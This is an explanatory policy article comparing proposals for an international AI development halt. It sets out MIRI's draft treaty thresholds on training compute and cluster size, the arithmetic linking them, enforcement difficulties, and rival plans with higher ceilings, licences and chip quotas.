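# What a near-total AI halt would still allow, and what it would cost to verify

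## What a halt prohibits and what it leaves running

A halt on AI development is an agreement among governments to stop work on more capable general AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give the usual reasons for a halt: AI systems could escape human control, help someone design a biological weapon, provoke a war between rival states or give a few people unchecked power. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that has also published a full draft treaty.

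Few proposals for a halt would stop all AI computing. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition against large training runs. People could still train small models, build AI for driving or medicine, and use existing chatbots.

The amount of computing that a halt still allows is its permitted-compute floor, or simply the floor. It has two thresholds: work below the lower one needs no permission, work between the two needs approval, and work above the upper one is illegal.

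### Training, post-training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that set the strength of connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Training is computing that sets or changes these numbers. A training program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the initial stage ("pre-training") takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

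Post-training is further training of an existing model. A developer might train a general model on a large collection of X-ray images, or reward it each time it solves a mathematics problem. This stage needs less computing power but more human labour than pre-training.

Inference is running a trained model without changing its weights, as when someone asks an AI system to plan a trip. The distinction matters legally in the MIRI draft, which does not count writing a cleverer prompt as a training method because the weights stay the same. Yet inference can also improve performance. Reasoning systems work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing per question and gives better results in mathematics, coding and science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing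 during inference. A rule that limits only pre-training would therefore still allow both ways of improving performance.

The same chips do all of this work. Each step of training begins by running the model forward, exactly as in inference, and then calculates the adjustments. Both parts consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips are built to do quickly. NVIDIA advertises its H100 data-centre chip as up to four times as fast as the previous generation at training a model of GPT-3's size and up to 30 times as fast at running a large chatbot. An inspector who finds a building full of H100s can tell how much computing the owner can do, but not which kind. For this reason Barnett and colleagues treat the abilities to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government would have to build. Chips that could run models but not train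 them efficiently would ease the problem, but Barnett and colleagues judge that such chips still need significant effort before anyone could use them in practice.

### Measuring computing

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of arithmetic operations and measures the total size of a training run. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second and measures how fast a chip or cluster works. FLOP is like distance, and FLOP/s is like speed. Confusing the two is the most common way to misread a proposal.

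The MIRI draft sets its upper threshold for training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so the draft would ban even runs a hundred times smaller than those.

Chips differ in speed, so drafters count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, meaning that the chip uses 16 binary digits for each number. With 8-bit numbers, the chip works twice as fast, at about 1,980 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's specification lists double that figure because it includes the speedup from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, notes that the starred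 values should be halved when sparsity isn't used.

If a treaty converted every operation into its 16-bit equivalent, a developer could halve the declared size of a run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

### Three ways to draw the floor

The MIRI draft regulates training runs by size. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ require approval, and anything larger is banned. The draft uses computation as a stand-in for what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict that before training. A developer can estimate the total before starting, so the rule is easy to follow in good faith. But a FLOP total has no physical form, so an inspector has to reconstruct it from records or by monitoring the chips while they run.

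A cluster limit is the largest group of connected AI chips that an owner may keep outside monitored facilities. The MIRI draft sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips can be counted because they are physical objects that have invoices and serial numbers and draw power. The draft also defines "connected", since an owner could otherwise avoid the limit by spreading one cluster over several rooms. Chips count as connected if they share a location, if their machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly on the same task.

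A halt can use the size of a data centre as a proxy for its number of chips. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, takes this approach. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that also have either very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. The bill's power threshold would therefore be about 20,000 H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times the MIRI limit. The bill also covers any site that develops or operates AI models "at scale", but gives no number for this. Existing data centres could keep running as they are.

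A law can allow some activities **by purpose or type of use**. Examples include permitting inference while banning training, and exempting narrow systems, meaning AI built for one application. The MIRI draft lets its technical authority exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, under supervision. Such rules can preserve much useful work that a numerical threshold alone would forbid, but someone has to decide what a system is for, and the categories have unclear boundaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of its kind to many other tasks, even though it looks like a narrow system.

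A rule can also set its limit by capability rather than computing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An agency would have to decide case by case which systems meet that definition.

### Why a halt is still a threshold rule

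A halt that permits some computing has the same form as the licensing schemes that its supporters often consider too weak, because both draw a line between permitted and prohibited computing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set a training size above which all runs are illegal, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. What people call a near-total halt is the strict end of this scale. Its threshold is lower, but regulators will face the same difficulties as with other thresholds in choosing the number, measuring against it, and stopping people from splitting their work to stay under it.

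A halt would exempt some AI partly because people value what they already have. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in daily life when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February 2026. Barnett and colleagues list both political viability and the preservation of AI's benefits among the design requirements of a halt. Preserving the benefits makes a halt more politically viable, because a government will sign more readily if it can keep its hospitals' software running.

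Other exemptions cover activities that a halt could not feasibly prevent. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, and no authority can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They concluded that it was feasible to stop large modifications to these models but not to stop people from using them. Their draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

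Ordinary computers pose a similar problem. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a low enough threshold would cover computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Barnett and colleagues give the tools for doing so their lowest rating for technical readiness, which is for measures that have no working prototype.

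Some of these exemptions would be harder to remove than others. Governments could give up AI services if they were frightened enough, and some proposals would go further and remove the chips. Governments could not so easily recall published models or search every house, so some AI use would continue even under a treaty that allowed none.

The exemption for inference is also conditional. Both MIRI papers acknowledge that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, limits on training come too late and governments must control its use as well. The judgement that existing models were safe to leave running was made in 2025 about that year's models.

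### How a training limit becomes a cluster limit

The limit on training runs and the limit on clusters are connected by simple arithmetic:

time = FLOP allowed ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a training run achieves only a share of their top speed, called utilisation. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, a cluster of 16 H100s performs 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. It reaches 10²² FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. At 16-bit precision, both times double.

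The same formula gives the times for other clusters:

| H100s | To 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | To 10²³ FLOP (limit for post-training) | To 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for all training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 128 | 22 hours | 9 days | 91 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The cluster limit thus helps enforce the training limit. Nobody has to watch the owner of 16 chips very closely, because breaking the ban on new models would take two years of uninterrupted computing. The protection is much weaker for post-training, where the same owner would reach the limit in ten weeks. It also depends on clusters staying separate. Eight owners of 16 chips each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months if they pooled their hardware without losing efficiency.

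The formula cannot be used to calculate how capable the trained model will be. That depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the computing needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes two years to train on 16 chips today would take eight months on the same chips if training began a year from now.

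### Where a low line puts the difficulty

A low compute threshold is attractive because it leaves a wide margin between what the law permits and what its drafters fear. Regulators can refuse a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or anything near it, without deciding whether it is safe.

But the lower the threshold, the more people and machines are close to it. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly sixteen H100s, by MIRI's estimate, whereas only a few companies can assemble 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching the chips that authorities know about, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect watching and tracking to remain workable as the threshold falls, but not finding hidden chips. Without deliberate concealment, facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, but detection becomes much harder below that size.

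A low limit on computing could avoid the problems of threshold rules or make them harder to solve. Which happens depends on whether small-scale computing stays harmless as methods improve, whether inspectors can find a cluster slightly over the limit and tell what its chips are doing, and how much governments would pay to find out.

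## The case for a low floor with monitored chips

Scher and colleagues published the MIRI draft in November 2025 with a commentary on its main numbers. On the same day, their team explained its reasoning at greater length in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. They argue that because nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a dangerous AI, governments should set the limit below the amount used to train existing models.

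Scher and colleagues are worried about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as an AI so much better than humans at thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't test for that before the model exists, so the draft adds a presumption that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build ASI. Where the limits are set therefore matters a great deal, because a company that trained a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no exemption would be in the same legal position as one that set out to build a superintelligence.

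### The rules and who can change them

The draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It also requires owners to place a cluster in a monitored facility if its AI chips exceed 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of total memory.

To get a training run approved, a developer must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the training data and estimate the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must then agree in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. During the run, the treaty's technical authority can request copies of the half-trained model and pause the work if it finds worrying abilities. MIRI puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars, so a run at the bottom of the approval band would cost about $10,000. Two governments would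 therefore have to approve a project that a small company could easily afford.

The rule on clusters would let large data centres stay where they are and in private hands, as long as inspectors can check that the chips are running old models and not training new ones. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. They suggest the US government could compel such moves through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

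Scher and colleagues describe all of these numbers as best guesses, and the technical authority can propose new ones. If waiting would be a security risk, the authority's director can change a threshold at once, but only for thirty days. After that, the change needs approval from the Executive Council. The United States and China are the Council's initial members and each has a veto, so either could let an emergency tightening lapse.

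### Why the ban starts below existing models

MIRI says the upper threshold is meant to give the world the most advanced AI it can have without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. The threshold limits computing rather than capability because it may be too late to contain a model by the time developers can test it.

Developers can forecast what a larger model will gain by training several small models, plotting each one's error against the computing it used, and extending the curve. MIRI gives two reasons why these "scaling laws" can't show how much computing would make a model dangerous. First, the curve predicts how well a model guesses the next piece of text, and nobody can reliably translate that score into an ability such as doing AI research. Second, the curve assumes that training methods and data stay the same, but both were improving rapidly in 2025. MIRI thinks reliable predictions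 might become possible if a halt froze methods and data. The drafters would still have to choose the first limit without those predictions.

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The argument holds only if stopping too early is much less harmful than stopping too late. MIRI concedes that a threshold set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table", but its case depends on governments being able to reverse that loss by raising the limit later, while nobody could reverse the loss from stopping too late.

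In November 2025 the team also had reasons to think the cliff might be near. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI had announced a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automated research would be dangerous in itself, and it would make a halt harder to police, because inspectors can interview a few thousand human specialists but not copies of a model.

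Uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it would support a limit of 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP about as well as 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because it is slightly below the computing used to train several models that were close to the state of the art in mid-2025. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b. The team judged that even the strongest models of that time, which used far more, weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A limit of 10²⁴ therefore keeps new models in a range that people had already explored without disaster.

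Earlier treaties have set limits below what states already possessed. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which led the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. The AI draft would require less in one respect, because states could keep using their existing models, though they couldn't build successors.

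Some supporters of a halt might want a low limit because even small improvements on today's models could eliminate jobs. MIRI's stated aim is to prevent ASI and other unacceptably dangerous systems. It hopes the dangerous level is some way above the best existing models, and it proposes a limit below them only because it doesn't know how far above. With better evidence, MIRI's reasoning would allow a higher limit, but people worried about jobs would still oppose it.

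### How long the margin lasts

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave little margin below existing models. MIRI expects one or two years to pass before such an agreement takes effect. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run will by then produce what took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, R1 and gpt-oss-120b were trained with computing in that range, so the limit would from the start allow models as capable as those it was meant to stay below. The real rate may be much higher. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis that estimated it at perhaps sixtyfold a year, in which case 10²⁴ FLOP would, after one year, produce what had taken 6 × 10²⁵.

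The draft pairs its limits on computing with a ban on research into more capable general AI and more efficient ways of training it. Without the ban, people could make up for the missing computing with better methods, and the thresholds would gradually stop being effective. The authors say they aren't excited about restricting research, which they consider normally a bad idea. They hope to keep the restriction narrow, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

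MIRI calls the result a gamble and names two bets. The first is that nobody can train ASI with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods and data that existed before the agreement. Nobody checks runs below 10²² FLOP, so a developer could use forbidden new methods in them. The second bet is that whatever researchers discover illegally won't be enough to build ASI at that scale. Higher limits would involve the same kind of bets with worse odds. But experience with existing models can't do much to support the second bet, because it concerns discoveries that nobody has made yet.

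### The two lower thresholds

The approval threshold of 10²² FLOP is meant to leave ordinary people alone. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues reason that no hobbyist would do that much computing by accident. Models trained at this scale had so far appeared innocuous. In the band above the threshold, developers may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical authority can test the finished models, so it would notice if a given amount of computing began to produce more capable models than before.

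This threshold protects against accidents much better than against cheating. Scher and colleagues accept that someone with undeclared chips could feasibly reach 10²² FLOP. An owner of 16 H100s who ran them for two weeks instead of one would break the law, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

The 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training would stop large modifications to existing models while allowing small ones. MIRI's account of the thresholds gives no separate reason for this figure. The figure also fits the cluster limit poorly, because 16 H100s could reach it in 73 days and do five times the permitted amount of post-training in a year.

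The paper defends the 16-chip limit partly on the ground that two years is an impractical time to train a model. But post-training to 10²³ FLOP within that limit would take only 73 days, which is practical. To make it take two years as well, the limit would have to fall to 1.6 H100-equivalents, far below what the paper considers enforceable. The shorter time matters because post-training starts from a finished model. Someone who starts with one of the strongest published models benefits from all the computing its developer put in, in addition to the 10²³ FLOP.

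### Why sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues convert other chips into H100-equivalents by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. For an H100 at 16-bit precision, that is 989 trillion × 16, or 15,824 trillion, and a cluster may hold up to sixteen times as much. At 8-bit precision the chip does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so the product is practically the same, and an owner can't make a cluster count as smaller by quoting a different precision.

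The separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes equals the memory of 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. It applies even if the cluster is slow. An owner who bought chips of H100 speed with twice the memory could keep only eight of them. The limit is meant to stop people from training one large model across many small sites. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes the usual method for groups of chips, in which each group works on different data and the groups then exchange their adjustments to the weights. If each site has to hold its own copy of the model, a cap on each site's memory also limits the size of the model that the sites can train together.

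NVIDIA's H100s commonly come eight to a server, so a laboratory with two such servers in a building is exactly at the limit, and adding a third makes all three a covered cluster. A single rack of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system, with 72 chips, is over the limit, as are a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips and every supercomputer.

The main reason given for choosing 16 is that a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is also meant to spare consumers, since very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips and a few old gaming consoles would not exceed it. However, a well-funded university laboratory is already about at the limit, and any that is somewhat better equipped would be monitored.

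The remaining reason is that even smaller clusters would be too hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their chosen limit is well inside the difficult range, and MIRI acknowledges that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The team considered favouring higher thresholds because they are easier to monitor, but decided not to give this much weight.

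That admission matters little for a cluster of exactly 16 chips, which is legal and doesn't need to be found. Its owner could break the 10²⁴ limit only with a run of 730 days, which MIRI calls unprecedentedly long and thinks inspectors might detect. Larger clusters are illegal and could break the limit sooner. A hidden cluster of 32 H100s would need one year, and one of 100 would need about four months. A cluster of the size that MIRI expects to be quite difficult to find could therefore train a forbidden model within months. The draft's protection against the ban's most likely violators depends on finding such clusters, and MIRI isn't confident that they would be found.

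People may own single chips freely, so they could also build a cluster from them. The draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone is accumulating hardware. Scher and colleagues considered a compulsory register of every H100-class chip but left it out. They don't expect many chips to be left over once governments have catalogued the larger clusters, and they rely on whistleblowers to report some of those.

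### Earlier versions of the limit

The idea of a low ceiling is older than these numbers. In March 2023 MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in *TIME* that a proposed six-month pause was too little. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky 2023), proposed shutting down all large clusters and all large training runs, and capping the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. He gave no figure for the cap, but wanted it lowered over the years to compensate for more efficient training methods. DatacenterDynamics reported in *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* that he wanted the moratorium to be indefinite and worldwide. He said he might exempt AI trained solely for biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

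A cap can't keep falling for long. To offset threefold progress each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²² in a little over four years, and a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below two within two years. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Their draft allows the thresholds to be lowered, but it relies mainly on the research ban to avoid the need.

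In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares proposed that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, compared this limit with the tens of thousands of chips in a leading training run. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book's policy remedies draconian.

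Yudkowsky and Soares defend the figure on the book's website, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They agree that something would be lost, but nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so they argue that a limit that is too low would hold back only a few people with interesting projects. If the limit is too high, they say, "everyone dies". They see no point in working out exactly how large a data centre can safely be. This is a bolder version of MIRI's argument about fog, with a much lower estimate of what is lost by being cautious. It is more persuasive about private ownership of chips than about the ban on new models, because the ban would also hurt everyone who would have used those models.

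The draft treaty started with the same figure. In August 2025, Scher told an audience that it set the limit at about eight H100-equivalents, or $200,000 to $300,000 of hardware. Article II of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already sets the limit at 16. According to a footnote, this is twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" but likely still safe for some time. The November draft kept 16 and added the limit on memory.

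Doubling the number of chips halves the time a forbidden run takes. With eight H100s, it would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 146 days to reach the post-training limit. Scher and colleagues keep open the option of returning to an eight-chip limit, although they say the smaller clusters would be even harder to find. The thresholds for training runs have changed less than the chip limit. The website's *Article IV* already had 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI restated both, along with the 16-chip limit, in May 2026.

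### How far the limits lie below existing law

When MIRI posted its reasoning on the discussion site LessWrong, a sympathetic reader warned that politicians might dismiss the numbers out of hand. The draft would ban models that neither EU nor California law regards as especially risky. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models as a "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

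| FLOP | What the figure marks | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft: approval needed above this | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft: limit for post-training | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: limit for all training | 2 years |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 years |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 years |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120b | 10 years |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: systemic risk | 20 years |
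| 10²⁶ | California SB 53: frontier model | 200 years |

The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than on a safety analysis. MIRI replied that its team had largely concentrated on safety analysis, and that it hoped the post would also help regulators who are choosing thresholds now. This explains why the numbers differ, but it does not reduce the political difficulty. A government that adopted the draft would have to tell voters that a model ten times smaller than the ones it only supervises is too dangerous to build.

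The thresholds differ partly because the laws and the draft have different purposes. A developer who passes the European or Californian threshold takes on extra duties but may carry on. The closest equivalent in the draft is the approval threshold at 10²² FLOP, a thousand times below the European threshold and ten thousand times below the Californian one. The ban at 10²⁴ has no counterpart in either law. A legislator can consistently hold that models below 10²⁵ FLOP don't need special paperwork in today's conditions and that a world trying to stop AI development should allow nothing above 10²⁴, but can't cite the existing laws as support for the lower number.

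Another reader raised a harder objection, that a plan should start from what governments can enforce. The reader thought it possible that someone could build ASI with 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 27 hours of work for a single H100, and concluded that a plan shouldn't depend on preventing this. A legal cluster of 16 chips would finish such a run in under two hours. Scher and colleagues concede the general point, writing that their agreement would not be robust if researchers succeeded with an approach to AI that needs far less computing. The case for a low floor therefore assumes that the dangerous amount of computing, though unknown, is more than people can do unnoticed on hardware they may legally keep.

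## The case for higher limits, licences and quotas

Some people who want to prevent superintelligence would allow a thousand times as much computing as the MIRI draft does. Others would slow research down instead of limiting the size of training runs.

A halt sets a stopping point that nobody may pass until governments change the rule, while a slowdown only delays new capabilities. "Pacing", a word that became popular in 2026, usually means a slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and complains that nobody knows what that would involve.

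By this test, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) both propose halts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a temporary halt called a Compute Pause Button. All three plans would ban training runs above some ceiling. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to cap the share of computing that companies use for research, which is a slowdown. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants a slowdown but rejects a halt.

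### Four ceilings compared

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten listed the thresholds of the MIRI draft and the three other halts. Their list gives speeds in FLOP/s. An H100 runs at almost 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is about 100 H100s and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is about 10,000.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on speeds above | Oversight of training from | Oversight of hardware from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
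| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | no figure | 10²² FLOP (approval) | 16 H100s (monitoring) |
| Pause Button paper | 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* (figures from Koopmanschap and Barten) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s, licence) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP (reporting) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s, reporting) |

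Koopmanschap and Barten treat Aguirre's lower thresholds as the points where licensing starts. In his main text, these thresholds only require a company to report how much computing its models use, and licences depend on what a system can do. The Pause Button figure is also doubtful. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of the ceilings that regulators consider, and crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny" rather than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the later list may record what the group had in mind.

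The speed limits serve different purposes. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run needs more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* reinforces its limit on training, much as MIRI's chip limit does. Aguirre's limit applies to running a model. It caps the computing per second that one AI system, including any connected models and software, may use to produce its outputs. The MIRI draft has no equivalent for old models, but Aguirre's cap of 100,000 H100s for a single system is very generous.

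MIRI's plan would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, whereas *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, regardless of how much compute it uses. The licence rule would cover small but effective changes that a numerical limit misses, but somebody would have to judge whether each modification had made the model more capable.

### Why Aguirre would set the ceiling higher

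Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP was above every AI system that existed when he wrote. He expected the number to move up or down as people learned how capability grows with computing. His strongest argument for it is that few companies could come near it, so few would need monitoring. He thinks governments could check compliance with the help of a handful of large firms, most of which earn only a small part of their revenue from AI chips. Regulators would collect totals of computing used and wouldn't need direct access to models or data. A university laboratory with 20 H100s would be monitored under the MIRI draft but not under Aguirre's proposal.

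The plan could also begin in one country. In *Appendix B* to the essay, the US government asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It then presses other countries to do the same, and may lift the pause if they refuse. Within about a year it adds a system of oversight and licensing.

Aguirre concedes that a high cap would probably stop only a runaway to superintelligence. Unless the cap is quite low, he writes, it is unlikely to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to disrupt society. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and he would use liability to discourage companies from building them. Developers would be liable for harm caused by such a system even if nobody could prove they had been careless.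 Everyone involved in building and providing the system would share the liability, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. A company could avoid the stricter rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive (able to do little on its own initiative).

Legislators can clarify liability quickly, before anyone has written detailed safety standards. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. But the threat of a lawsuit is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that would cause damages exceeding the company's worth, or leave nobody to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability ultimately isn't the right tool for large-scale risks, and would follow it with tiered licences. Developers of weaker systems would only have to notify the regulator, while those in the top tier would have to give numerical guarantees of safety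 before they started building.

He also argues that people would lose surprisingly little under a cap. Many of the most impressive AI systems are narrow, and AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that the models then available could drive 20 or 30 years of strong growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. These points support a cap, but they don't favour a high one. Even if GPT-4 had taken 10²⁶ FLOP, AlphaFold would have taken 10²¹, which the MIRI draft allows without permission. And if existing models are enough for decades of growth, people would lose less from a ban on larger ones. The case for 10²⁷ over 10²⁴ therefore has to depend on enforcement and politics.

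On safety, the higher limit fits poorly with Aguirre's own conditions. He considers AI tools "probably manageable" as long as they stay about as powerful as the most advanced systems of his time. The largest training runs passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so his ceiling left room for runs several times larger. Better methods would also get more out of the same amount of computing. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year, and he warns that a fixed limit wouldn't stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would do what had taken about 1.6 × 10²⁸. Faster hardware is a separate problem, because fewer chips are needed to reach a given speed. Aguirre puts his reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at about 1,000 H100s, but at only about 100 of NVIDIA's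 newer B200 chips, which together cost around $5 million.

Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralised than his own plan, *Keep the Future Human*. *A Narrow Path* would rely on outright prohibitions and have a single international body do all work on the most advanced AI for everybody. His plan would let many companies compete below the ceiling, so the two plans could have quite different results even with the same ceiling. Aguirre would support *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan does.

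### Quotas on chips and on operations

The Pause Button paper says little about where the ceiling should be and much more about how a government could enforce one. One of its tools is a quota on chip production. Governments would agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, divide a permitted total among their manufacturers and license the factories. They could tighten or relax the quota as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need.

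A production quota slows the growth of the world's computing power but doesn't limit the use of chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If each ran at half an H100's 8-bit speed, together they could finish about 600 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A quota on new chips would therefore have to come with rules for using existing ones.

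For this, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest "offline licensing", a quota on operations. Each chip gets a budget of calculations, and when it has used them up it stops or becomes very slow until the authority issues a new licence. An inspector can deliver the licence by hand, so this works even in a data centre with no internet connection. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers unlock later for a fee. In normal times the authority could renew licences automatically, and in an emergency it could refuse, which would stop the chips wherever they were. The floor is therefore adjustable, since the same equipment can enforce a generous limit one month and a complete stop the next.

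Manufacturers could add such licences to existing chips within about a year by updating the firmware, the low-level program that controls a chip, but a skilled owner might remove the update or forge a licence. Tamper-proof hardware would be more secure but would need several years of research. A budget for each chip would not by itself limit the size of a model, because a developer can split a large training run into parts that each stay within their budget.

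Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a way to keep a ceiling up to date. Testers would measure models on a broad set of tasks, and regulators would lower the ceiling whenever a model reached a given score with less computing than before. This would replace guesses about algorithmic progress with measurements. But regulators could respond only after somebody had trained the more efficient model, so the ceiling would always lag, and the group accepts that it would need a substantial safety margin.

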